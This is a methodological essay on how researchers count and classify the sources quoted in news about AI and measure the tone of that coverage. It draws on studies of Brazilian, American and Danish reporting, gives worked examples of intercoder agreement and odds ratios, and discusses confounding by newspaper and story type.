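The label "organisation" covers Google, a university, a trade union and a court, so a recogniser cannot measure how much of the news is about industry unless the names are classified again. Cen and colleagues used a language model to sort the names into 11 types, including company, academic institution, government body, and nonprofit or civil society. Hernandes and Corsi counted how many of the 20 most frequent names were related to large technology companies. They did not calculate industry's share of all the names in the articles, and many rarely mentioned professors and campaigners could together account for a lot of mentions without any of them reaching the top 20.

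### The Brazilian list

These are the ten most frequent names in the 3,560 articles:

| Rank | Name | Mentions | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT | 2,922 | OpenAI's chatbot |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2,536 | AI company |
| 3 | Google | 2,465 | Technology company |
| 4 | Microsoft | 1,944 | Technology company |
| 5 | Brazil | 1,835 | Country |
| 6 | United States | 1,744 | Country |
| 7 | Sam Altman | 1,070 | Chief executive of OpenAI |
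| 8 | Nvidia | 1,033 | Chip company |
| 9 | Bard | 841 | Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini |
| 10 | Meta | 804 | Technology company |

The next ten are Elon Musk, Samsung, China, Amazon, the electoral court (TSE), "Internet", Twitter, Instagram, Intel and Apple. Hernandes and Corsi report that 15 of the 20 relate to big technology companies, which they interpret as a high concentration of industry sources.

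The list shows that these companies, their products and their leaders were named most often. But it counts mentions, so it cannot show that they were the sources. Four of the 15 names are products or platforms, and only two are people. If a lawyer for *The New York Times* accuses OpenAI of copying the newspaper's articles, OpenAI is counted even though the source is its opponent. The Brazilian articles covered the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI.

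The 15 names represent ten companies or owners, because ChatGPT, OpenAI and Altman belong together, as do Google and Bard, Meta and Instagram, and Musk and Twitter, which he owned. Grouping the names this way widens OpenAI's lead over Google from 71 mentions in the published list to 3,222 (6,528 against 3,306).

Even the order of the first three depends on the method. In a plain word count of the same articles, "Google" appears 3,127 times and "ChatGPT" 3,054 times, which puts Google ahead. The recogniser found nearly all the occurrences of "ChatGPT" but only about four-fifths of those of "Google". One likely reason is that it treated "Google Bard" or "Google Cloud" as a separate name.

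The published list also contains a mistake. It ranks Apple 20th with 795 mentions, but that count would place it 12th, between Musk with 798 and Samsung with 641. Either the count or the rank is wrong. The finding about 15 of the 20 names still holds if only the rank is wrong, or if Apple's true count was slightly below Intel's 388.

### Total mentions and numbers of articles

A name can get a high total from many articles or from a few that repeat it. Suppose a researcher has five articles about AI in schools:

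| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Article 5 | Total mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Education ministry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The company ranks first by total mentions because one article is a profile of it, while the ministry ranks first by the number of articles that mention it. Both rankings are valid, but total mentions better reflect how much attention a name gets, and the number of articles better reflects how often a reader would come across it.

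Hernandes and Corsi published total mentions, so Altman's 1,070 could have come largely from the 143 articles that LDA assigned to his dismissal and return as head of OpenAI in November 2023, if each used his name six or seven times. They checked for this kind of problem by plotting the top ten names over time. Altman's mentions rose during that episode, but most of the names appeared regularly throughout the eight months. A single event therefore does not explain the whole list, though a few articles each month still could.

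*Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative industries, ranks public figures by the number of articles they appear in. Altman comes first with 32, and Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, comes second with 30. The ranking is headed "The voices", so it has the same problem as the Brazilian list, and counting articles did not solve it.

Neither count shows whether a name was important to the story. Gabín, Ares and Parapar (2025), in *Who Is the Story About?*, asked four professional annotators to read 50 news articles, mostly about finance and companies, and mark the organisations whose actions or situation were the focus of each. The articles contained 411 candidate organisations, about eight per article. Most were not marked, since a report on one company's earnings may also name its competitors, its partners and a regulator.

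The annotators often disagreed about the rest. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.35 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the same annotators and a language model given two worked examples ranged from 0.27 to 0.43. Gabín and colleagues describe this as comparable to the agreement among humans, which is generous, as the model averaged about 0.33 and the humans about 0.43.

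### Language models as recognisers

Researchers can now ask a general-purpose language model to list the names in an article, without training a recogniser first. On Levchenko's Russian announcements, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with spaCy's 0.83. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.69. Almost all the names it returned were correct, but it missed nearly a third of the names in the texts, which would make it a poor choice for counting.

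Smaller models that researchers can run on their own computers have done much worse without training. Sarcinelli and Silva (2025), in *Local LLM Ensembles for Zero-shot Portuguese Named Entity Recognition*, tested five of them on Portuguese, the language of the Brazilian study. The best had an F1 of 0.61 on general texts, compared with 0.87 for an older type of model trained on labelled examples. Letting several models vote on each name improved the results on four of the five collections of text, but the combined models never matched the trained one.

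Training closes the gap between language models and older recognisers. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight small open models on labelled text and tested them on a standard collection of English news. With the best output format, all eight reached an F1 between 93 and 94 percent, about the same as the best older recognisers. When the models had to give the exact position of each name in the text, however, the average fell to 62 percent, because language models are bad at counting characters. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found a similar effect in medical texts with 113 categories of entity, where the best untrained model had an F1 of 34 percent and trained ones reached 88 to 91 percent.

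Language models also make different mistakes from older name-recognition programs. Zhan and colleagues compared the errors of one older program with those of a trained Llama model. Missed names made up 45.5 percent of the older program's errors and 13.7 percent of Llama's. Llama more often gave a name the wrong type or marked something as a name that human annotators had not. In one example, the older program missed the Italian rugby player Marcello Cuttitta and Llama found him. Researchers studying AI news who switched to a language model might therefore find more little-known people than before and mistake the increase for a change in the news.

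Most of the models in these tests are small or more than a year old, so the results probably understate what a researcher could achieve in late 2026. Cen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and ran it twice on every document. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect they checked, four had sources that they could no longer check, and one had a wrong detail. This is good evidence of precision but not of recall, because the sample included only relationships the model had found. To estimate recall, someone still has to read a set of articles in full and mark every name.

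## Establishing who is quoted, for whom they speak and what tone the article takes

A list of names shows who was mentioned in the news. To learn about sources from it, researchers also need to know which of those people were quoted, who they worked for, and whether the article was favourable to AI.

Counting the people an article names, rather than those it quotes, distorts the results. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) analysed AI news from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States both by hand and with name-recognition software. The software overestimated politicians' role in the debate, because journalists often name people without quoting them. It also underestimated the role of journalists, who supplied much of the context in their own words.

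### Linking statements to speakers

Quote attribution means linking each statement in an article to the person who made it. In the sentence "The program is not ready for patients, the researcher warned", software has to find the statement, the reporting verb ("warned") and the speaker ("the researcher"), then search earlier paragraphs for the researcher's name. Pronouns can also make the speaker hard to identify. In "Dr Lind showed Dr Okafor the results, and she called them disappointing", grammar alone does not show which doctor was disappointed.

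Software that finds sourced statements by looking for quotation marks would miss most of them. For *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026), trained students marked every statement that 43 American news articles attributed to a source. Only 43 percent of the 645 statements contained a direct quotation.

The researchers then gave the articles to 13 language models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 84 percent of the statements, and the worst, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 62 percent. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 77 percent on an earlier version of the test, which used 34 articles. In that version, the researchers checked names only for the statements a model had found. If they did the same in 2026, Gemini's 80 percent for names means it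 found the statement and named the right source for about two-thirds of all statements.

The models did well on quotes with a named speaker, quotation marks and the word "said". They did worse on paraphrases, less common verbs and unnamed groups. Three models missed a sentence that began "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". Such errors would make companies look more dominant in AI news, as recognisers' failure to detect obscure names does, because warehouse workers who dislike a new scheduling program may appear only as "several employees".

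CJR's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* reports better results. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven models on 20 articles about the war in Afghanistan. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini both reached an F1 of 94 percent for direct and paraphrased quotes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first in the Santa Clara test, so the model cannot explain the ten-point difference. The articles, instructions, definitions and scoring all differed. The BBC's older program Citron had reached about 60 percent on a different set of articles.

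Smaller programs can also attribute quotations well, at least in fiction. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a program that matched 94.5 percent of quotations in 22 English novels to the right speaker and ran over a thousand times faster than language-model methods. That speed would be useful for a collection of 100,000 articles. The program may be less accurate on news, because an article may introduce a new speaker in every paragraph, while a novel has hundreds of pages to establish its characters.

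Some statements are hard to attribute, even for a human reader. One article in the Santa Clara tests, about Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, relied on "three people who were on the call", who are sources but won't appear in any list of names. If a reporter quotes an executive's email that an employee has leaked, Vincent and colleagues count the employee as the source. For a study of whose opinions reach readers, the executive is the better choice because the email expresses her opinion.

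An article can also quote people without relying on their words as evidence. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025), in *FactAppeal*, labelled 3,226 news sentences by how each supported its factual claims. In their example, an article quotes Elon Musk as saying that his Starship will one day land on Mars, but does not offer his word as evidence that it will. Counting quotations does not distinguish that sentence from one in which an engineer explains why a rocket failed.

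Mor-Lan and colleagues separated experts, who have general knowledge of a subject, from active participants, who took part in the events. By that rule, an engineer who describes her own company's chatbot is a participant, and an outside computer scientist who assesses it is an expert. Their best model had an F1 of 0.84 for finding the words that identify a source, but only 0.62 for classifying the source as an expert.

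### Deciding for whom a source speaks

Coders usually start with what the article says about a source. In the 43 American articles, 79 percent of the statements by named people came with a title, such as "mayor" or "professor". Articles may also explain elsewhere why someone is in the story, for example as the parent of a child who was a victim of discrimination. Language models are bad at finding these explanations. The best one matched the students' answers 56 percent of the time.

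An article can give a source's job title accurately but leave out a second job, so coders should also check university staff pages, company websites and the declarations of interest in the source's research papers. It makes sense to record the affiliations given in the article separately from those found in these checks. Readers can take into account the affiliations the article gives, but testing the claim that experts favour their institutions requires knowing their actual affiliations.

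Many AI researchers have two affiliations. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade, until he left Google in May 2023. A coder who has to choose one will either leave out his link to Google or treat a university professor as a company spokesman. Recording both avoids this, as long as the researcher decides before counting whether such people belong to industry, academia or a group of their own.

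Vicsek et al. avoid the choice by asking whether a source is invested in the AI product under discussion. Their category includes both business figures and university researchers directly involved in developing it. A professor who praises a program from her own laboratory is therefore an invested source, even if she has never worked for a company. She is not invested when she comments on someone else's program, so coders have to decide again for every article.

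The date of the article matters because people change jobs. For a story from 2022, Hinton's affiliations are Google and Toronto. For one from June 2023, he is a former Google employee. A coder who applies his current affiliation to both stories will wrongly record him as an independent academic in the first. Archived web pages can show where someone worked at the time. *Counting on Diversity*, a study of how American news organisations track their sources, distinguishes audits of past coverage from tracking in real time. Tracking in real time is easier for newsrooms because reporters can ask sources where they work.

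Former staff need a separate code because some may still own shares in the company, while others may have resigned in protest. Funding also needs its own code, with a time limit, such as grants received in the three years before the article. If the coder finds no company funding, the entry should be "none found" rather than "none", because many grants are not public.

Finally, people do not always speak for their employer. One of the American articles quoted Kathy Wilcot, a member of the University of Nebraska's governing board, who stressed that she was speaking for herself, not the university. Vincent and colleagues show three models' answers for this sentence. Two found no such statement, and the third returned a different one. Anyone relying on those results would have counted her as speaking for the university.

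### Measuring tone

The most direct way to measure tone is to have people read the articles and note the benefits and drawbacks of AI that each one mentions. Vicsek et al. trained three graduate students to do this. The students counted possible benefits the same as certain ones unless the article called them unlikely, so "AI could cure cancer" and "AI has shortened waiting times" would each count as a benefit. Calling an article benefit-dominant also requires a rule for weighing benefits against drawbacks. Coders can count them, which gives a faster email program the same weight as a wrongful arrest, or judge the overall balance, which makes it harder for two people to agree.

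Zai and colleagues recorded the frame separately from the position for or against AI. Their automated method identified the topics fairly reliably but often failed to identify which side someone was on.

**Word lists.** Sentiment scores based on word lists are much cheaper. In the simplest version, a program subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and divides the result by the length of the text. This can go badly wrong:

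> The program caught deadly tumours that doctors had missed, and fewer patients died.

A typical list would classify "deadly", "tumours", "missed" and "died" as negative and no words in the sentence as positive, giving a score of −4 ÷ 13, or about −0.31. Yet the sentence describes a program that saves lives. Articles about medical AI are especially prone to this error because they have to name the diseases.

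Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used a more advanced method, Latent Semantic Scaling, on 3,098 articles. It starts from a list of sentiment words and scores the other words in the articles by how close in meaning they are to those on the list. But a score built from separate words still cannot show whether the program caused the deaths or prevented them. They also used a list of terms for risks such as surveillance and biased data. This can show that an article mentions a risk, but not whether anyone in it thinks the risk is serious.

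Another approach, frame semantics, looks at the situation that a sentence describes. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses "frame" to mean a type of situation with set roles, not the angle of a news story. A warning, for example, has a speaker and a topic. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic. The researchers ran a program called LOME on 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. It found 420,155 frames, and statements were the most common type.

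Unlike a sentiment score, this method can show who is warning about what. But a frame alone doesn't establish tone. The word "safe" can trigger a frame about risk, so a sentence that calls a program safe may be counted as being about danger. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences and decide whether AI was the source of the danger, the protection against it or neither.

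**Language models.** A language model can consider the whole article and follow written instructions, such as "count a benefit only if it comes from AI". It should have no trouble with the tumour sentence. Researchers still need to compare its answers with those of human coders, and recent studies of other tasks show how. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge whether sentences in news summaries matched the original articles. The model agreed with people on 94 percent of 880 sentences, though that task has more definite answers than judging tone does.

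The choice of examples for the comparison also matters. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to find news sentences that cited prediction market odds. Two people checked 303 items, and about 98 percent of the model's positive answers were correct. Like Cen and colleagues' check of extracted relationships, this measures precision, not recall. In a study of tone, checking only the articles that a model labeled cost-dominant would miss any critical articles it had labeled positive.

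Whatever the method, researchers can distinguish the reporter's tone from that of the sources by scoring the attributed statements and the remaining text separately. Paraphrase makes this difficult. If a reporter writes that a company "will present its revolutionary assistant on Monday, executives said", the word "revolutionary" could be the company's or the reporter's.

Reporters choose the verbs that introduce quotes, and these verbs can convey an opinion. "The company claimed that the program was safe" sounds more doubtful than "the company explained that the program was safe", although the statement is identical. *Quotegraph* (2025) describes research by Vuković and colleagues, who treat the growing use of such non-neutral verbs as evidence that news is becoming less objective.

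### How far two coders agree

If two people read the same article and disagree about its tone, at least one of them is not applying the rules as intended, or the rules are unclear. Researchers therefore have several people code some of the same articles and calculate their intercoder reliability, which is how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

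Alpha is 1 if the coders always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two people label ten articles as benefit-dominant (B) or cost-dominant (C):

| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | B | B | B | B | B | B | C | C | C | C |
| Second coder | B | B | B | B | B | C | C | C | C | C |

They disagree only about article 6, so the observed disagreement is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 20 are different. There are 11 Bs and 9 Cs, so that chance is 2 × (11 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 19), or about 0.52. Alpha is 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.52), or about 0.81.

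Now suppose that the coders again disagree about one article, but both label the other nine benefit-dominant. There are 19 Bs and one C, so the chance of drawing two different labels is 2 × (19 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 19), or 0.10. This equals the observed disagreement, so alpha is 0. The coders still agree on 90 percent of the articles, but two people who labeled almost every article B without reading it would agree about as often.

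Simple percentages can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095. In the study of AI browsers, two annotators agreed on 87 percent of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.67. Ryazanov and colleagues report that their annotators agreed more than 75 percent of the time, but that figure alone does not show how much of the agreement was chance.

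Researchers usually aim for an alpha of at least 0.80, and the textbook page *Inter-Coder Agreement* gives 0.667 as Krippendorff's lower cut-off. An alpha of 0.80 means that the coders disagreed one-fifth as often as expected by chance, not that 80 percent of their labels are correct. Two coders told to use only the job title in the article can reach an alpha of 1 while misclassifying every professor who has a second job at a company.

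In a small sample, one disagreement can also change alpha a lot. If the two coders had disagreed about one more of the ten articles, alpha would have dropped from 0.81 to about 0.6. Alpha depends on how disagreements are weighted, too. In another of Krippendorff's examples, it is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally and 0.82 if the categories are ordered and near misses count for less. A researcher with the labels "positive", "balanced" and "negative" could justify either version, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

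Alpha also applies to one variable at a time, so coders can agree well on whether an article mentions a benefit and still disagree on whether a source is invested. Vicsek et al. coded 40 variables and report values "generally exceeding 0.80", so some may have been lower.

### One article, coded from start to finish

The following article is invented, along with everyone in it:

1. From September, schools in the county will mark homework with Scriba, a program from Marlow Labs.
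2. "Scriba will give teachers back five hours a week," said Helen Ward, a professor of education at Easton University.
3. In her tests, she added, the program agreed with teachers on nine essays out of ten.
4. Tom Reyes, chief executive of Marlow Labs, said that pupils would get their marks within minutes.
5. The Teachers' Alliance, which has criticised Marlow Labs before, warned that Scriba marks down good essays by pupils who are still learning English.
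6. The education minister, Paul Adeyemi, approved the contract with Marlow Labs in June.

The coder first finds four statements, in sentences 2 to 5. "She" in sentence 3 is Ward, so Ward has two statements, Reyes and the Teachers' Alliance have one each, and the minister has none. Language models tend to miss statements like sentence 5 because it has no quotation marks and uses "warned" instead of "said". Without it, the article would seem to contain no criticism.

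Next comes affiliation. The article calls Ward a professor, but Marlow Labs' website lists her as its paid head of research, a post she already held when the article appeared. This gives three ways of counting:

| What the coder counts | Company | University | Union | Government | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of names | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Statements, with Ward as a professor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
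| Statements, with Ward as a professor who also works for the company | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

Of the eight company mentions, four are of Marlow Labs, three of Scriba and one of Reyes. The company's similar shares in the first and last rows are a coincidence. The 67 percent comes mostly from the names of a firm and its product, and would be the same if every statement in the article came from a critic. The 75 percent comes from two people who work for the company and speak well of its program. It also depends on counting people with two employers as industry. If they had their own category, the company's share would again be 25 percent, with another 50 percent for Ward.

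For tone, the coder notes three benefits (time saved, reliable marks and quick results) and one cost (unfair marks for some pupils), so the article is benefit-dominant under a rule that simply counts them. The reporter's own sentences, 1 and 6, contain neither benefits nor costs, so the positive tone comes entirely from the sources. If the coder records Ward only as a professor, two of the three benefits come from a university researcher, and the article looks like evidence that independent experts are enthusiastic about Scriba. Once the coder adds her second job, all three benefits come from people on the company's payroll, and the only statement from anyone else is the union's warning.

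## Whether quoting supporters of AI makes coverage more optimistic

Vicsek et al. provide the most direct evidence on whether quoting supporters of AI makes coverage more optimistic, because they recorded both the sources and the tone of the same articles in three American newspapers. Articles were much more positive when the only people cited had a stake in the product under discussion. Vicsek et al. also write that the position of these sources "significantly influenced the framing", but this causal claim is harder to support than the association.

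### Sources and tone in three American newspapers

Vicsek et al. searched a newspaper database for articles with AI as a main subject that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published online between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. They kept the 208 articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph: 60 from the *Times*, 48 from the *Post* and 100 from the *Journal*. Three coders, whose reliability was generally high, recorded the benefits and costs that each article mentioned, the types of people it cited, and whether those people were invested in the product.

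Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The most common benefit, in 57 percent of articles, was that a system worked well, and the most common cost, in 53 percent, was that it had technical limits. An article dominated by costs may therefore report that a chatbot makes mistakes without presenting AI as dangerous. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fears of massive job losses.

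The tone differed greatly with the sources' stake in the product:

| Sources cited | Articles | Benefit-dominant | Neither | Cost-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46.1% | 21.7% | 32.2% |
| Only other sources, or none | 41 | 12.2% | 17.1% | 70.7% |
| All articles | 208 | 45.7% | 17.3% | 37.0% |

Vicsek et al. also grouped the articles by the kinds of people they cited. These groups overlap, because an article that cites both a manager and a senator belongs to two.

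| Source cited in the article | Articles | Benefit-dominant | Cost-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 51.0% | 30.3% |
| Expert, programmer or researcher without a company tie | 134 | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 14.3% | 62.9% |
| Activist | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Articles that cited unaffiliated experts were benefit-dominant almost as often as articles overall. Vicsek et al. explain this partly by noting that many of these experts are university researchers who are describing systems they are building themselves and may hope to attract funding.

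Comparing each group with the average is a little misleading, however. Three-quarters of all the articles cited someone from a company, so that group could never be far from the average. It is better to compare the articles that cited a type of source with those that did not, which the published figures allow:

| Type of source | Benefit-dominant with it | Benefit-dominant without it | Difference |
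|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in the product | 90 of 167 (54%) | 5 of 41 (12%) | +42 points |
| Company or business | 79 of 155 (51%) | 16 of 53 (30%) | +21 points |
| Expert without a company tie | 58 of 134 (43%) | 37 of 74 (50%) | −7 points |

A source's stake in the product is thus associated with a positive tone twice as strongly as a job in business is, while unaffiliated expertise has little association with tone. A newspaper that quoted professors who had built the same program instead of company engineers would probably not become much more critical.

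The figures for activists are much weaker evidence because only eight articles cited them. Seven of those were cost-dominant and one was benefit-dominant, so classifying one article differently would have moved either percentage by 12.5 points.

Optimism also differs slightly from benefits and costs because it concerns the future. Vicsek et al. found that articles citing only invested sources were almost four times as likely to include statements about a brighter future as articles citing only people without a stake. Grandiose language, such as calling AI revolutionary, was rare and usually confined to one or two sentences connected to industry figures developing the product. This suggests that the most enthusiastic claims came from the articles' sources.

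But the coverage overall was not especially enthusiastic, even though most of it cited businesspeople. In all three newspapers, statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype.

### How large the difference is

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of articles. Of the 52 articles that cited only invested sources, 37 were benefit-dominant, compared with 53 of the 115 that also cited other sources and 5 of the 41 that cited only other sources or nobody.

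Researchers often compare such groups with an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it occurs divided by the number in which it does not:

- Only invested sources: 37 ÷ 15 = 2.47
- Invested sources and others: 53 ÷ 62 = 0.85
- Only other sources, or none: 5 ÷ 36 = 0.14

The odds ratio is the odds for one group divided by the odds for another. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

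- Only invested sources compared with other sources or none: (37 ÷ 15) ÷ (5 ÷ 36) = 17.8
- Only invested sources compared with a mixture: (37 ÷ 15) ÷ (53 ÷ 62) = 2.9

In the first result, articles citing only invested sources were 5.8 times as likely to be benefit-dominant (71.2 ÷ 12.2), not 18 times. The odds ratio of 18 is larger because benefit-dominant articles were common in one of the groups. The two measures are nearly equal when an outcome is rare in both groups.

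Chance could have produced some of the difference, since the groups are small. The usual way to estimate how much is to calculate the standard error of the odds ratio's natural logarithm from the four counts:

√(1/37 + 1/15 + 1/5 + 1/36) ≈ 0.57

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 54. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 1/5 term, because only five articles in the last group were benefit-dominant. For the comparison with the mixed group, the interval is 1.4 to 5.8. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either difference, but the estimate of "18 times the odds" is very imprecise.

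The smaller odds ratio of 2.9 is also more useful to an editor. It compares stories that cite only people with a stake in the product with stories that also cite someone else. An editor can rarely leave the developer out of a story about its own product, but can tell the reporter to call another source.

### Newspapers and stories as alternative explanations

A confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both the choice of sources and the tone, can make the two correlated even if neither influences the other.

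In the *Journal*, 58 percent of articles were benefit-dominant, compared with 38 percent in the *Times* and 29 percent in the *Post*. The *Journal* is a business newspaper, so it may both quote more executives and cover their products more favourably. Some of the difference in tone between the groups of sources could therefore be due to the newspaper.

The newspaper probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. If only the newspaper mattered, the share of benefit-dominant articles in any group would lie between the *Post*'s 29 percent and the *Journal*'s 58 percent, apart from chance. Even if every article with only invested sources came from the *Journal*, and every article without them from the *Post*, the gap would be 29 points, but it is actually 59.

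**The type of story.** Just as launches attract eager developers, scandals attract critics. The company may also decline to comment on a scandal, which removes the invested source from an article that was going to be negative anyway. Some invented numbers show what this could do. Suppose that 80 percent of articles about launches are benefit-dominant and 10 percent of articles about scandals are, regardless of whom they cite:

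| Type of story | Only developers cited | Of these, benefit-dominant | No developers cited | Of these, benefit-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Scandal | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Total | 100 | 73 (73%) | 100 | 17 (17%) |

The totals resemble the American results, with an odds ratio of 13.2, but within each type of story the odds ratio is exactly 1. Replacing the developer with a critic in one of these articles would not change its tone. The overall ratio is higher only because developers appear mostly in stories about launches.

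The example requires a strong link between story type and tone, and Danish research suggests that such links exist. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. It found that 72 percent of the articles about efficiency, savings and financial results were positive, while 78 percent of the 27 articles about companies that used little or no AI were negative. At most 22 percent of the second group were therefore positive, a gap of at least 50 percentage points.

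Tone also varied by type of publication in Denmark. In trade media, 54 percent of articles were positive and 11 percent negative, compared with 38 percent positive and 34 percent negative in national news media. Local media had no negative articles.

Vestergaard and colleagues judged tone only by the headline and subheading. This avoids one problem with the American study, where a developer's praise in the fifth paragraph counts towards the tone of the article that quotes it. But in a first trial with five categories of tone, the three coders all agreed on only a quarter of the articles, so they reduced the categories to three. One headline they give as an example of negative coverage, "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", reads more like an argument for buying robots, and an enthusiast could well have been the source. Coverage can therefore be negative in tone because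 it quotes supporters of AI who complain that companies are too slow to adopt it.

Vestergaard and colleagues did not code sources, so their results cannot show whether developers were more common in the positive stories. Their categories also do not match the launches and scandals of the invented example. Their results do make it plausible that story type explains much of the American difference. But even if story type completely determined which sources appeared, story types would have to differ in tone by at least 59 points to explain the whole difference.

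Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing articles that are alike in other respects, usually with a regression, which estimates how one factor is related to an outcome when others are held constant. For example, Piper and Pearman used language models to extract the moral of each news article about AI, and found that cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions they studied. The gap fell to 5.0 points after they adjusted for whether each article was negative, neutral or positive. This adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

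Some of that reduction is expected, because a negative article is more likely to have a cautionary moral. A researcher studying sources should adjust for things settled before the reporter calls anyone, such as the newspaper and the event. Adjusting for something the sources affect, such as the headline, could hide part of their influence. Vicsek et al. have published their coded data, which should help other researchers compare articles within the same newspaper, though they may have to classify the events themselves.

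The group with the largest share of negative articles also combines two kinds of article. Some of its 41 articles cited only people without a stake, and others cited nobody. The American sample included opinion pieces, one of them by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two critics of the AI industry who had worked at Google. Critics who write an article are its authors, not its sources, so if their article cites nobody, it makes the group more negative but is not evidence about the effect of citing critics. The comparison between articles with only invested sources and those with a mixture avoids this problem because every article in it cites someone.

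Article length may still confound that comparison. A short report on a new product may have room to quote only the company, while a long feature has room for a developer, two professors and several objections. The feature would then quote more people and mention more drawbacks because it is longer.

The American results make it likely that sources have some influence on tone. The relation is strong, which newspaper ran the article can explain only about half of the largest gap, and quoted praise makes an article more positive almost automatically. But replacing one source with another in the same story probably has a much smaller effect than the odds ratio of 17.8, which is not an estimate of that influence.

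### Reporters who disagree with their sources

Eleven of the 52 articles that cited only invested sources were nevertheless cost-dominant. Vicsek et al. read these articles closely and found that the journalists had voiced their own negative opinions. A reporter who quotes only the developer can still point out that an earlier version failed, or that the company has not published its test results.

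Among articles that cited only invested sources, 38 percent were cost-dominant in the *Times* and 7 percent in the *Journal*. Vicsek et al. connect this difference with the *Times*'s reputation as a critical newspaper and the *Journal*'s focus on investment.

These figures also permit a rough comparison within each newspaper, which removes the differences between them:

| Newspaper | Cost-dominant, all articles | Cost-dominant, only invested sources cited |
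|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 27% | 7% |

In the *Times*, articles that relied on invested sources were nearly as likely to be cost-dominant as other articles, but in the *Journal* they were far less likely. There were only 11 cost-dominant articles across the three newspapers, so one or two more could have changed this pattern noticeably. The *Journal* may also have used such sources mostly for short business stories that raised few objections. If the pattern is real, the effect of invested sources on tone depends on whether the reporter is willing and able to question them in print.

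Such criticism can be blunt. In a 2021 *Times* article, the reporter Steve Lohr described IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted with grand promises, as "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". A reporter needs time and knowledge to make that judgment. Generalists on a deadline often have neither, so developers may influence tone most in the newsrooms with the fewest specialists.

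If a study measured only the share of company sources, a *Times* article that quoted an executive and then rebutted the executive's claims would count the same as a *Journal* article that quoted the executive without rebuttal.

### Expectations in British news

Hernandes and Corsi cite Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *What to expect when you're expecting robots* for the tone claim, but the article provides a different kind of evidence. It examines the persistent expectation in British news that AI will become part of social life on a large scale. Brennen and his co-authors argue that news outlets shape and amplify such expectations, and that this affects what the expectations can bring about. For instance, an expectation that AI will transform hospitals could help a company find investors long before any hospital has changed.

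Close reading of this kind can show how an optimistic article combines the outlets' two techniques, choosing sources and offering comparisons. For example, a reporter might quote a founder's forecast that software will soon detect most diseases, then compare AI with electricity. The comparison makes the forecast sound like something that has happened before. Vicsek et al. found similar comparisons, with electricity and even fire, among the examples of hype in the American articles.

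But a close reading does not establish how much more optimistic an article's sources make it. To measure that, Brennen and his co-authors would have needed to compare articles that quoted supporters with similar articles that did not.

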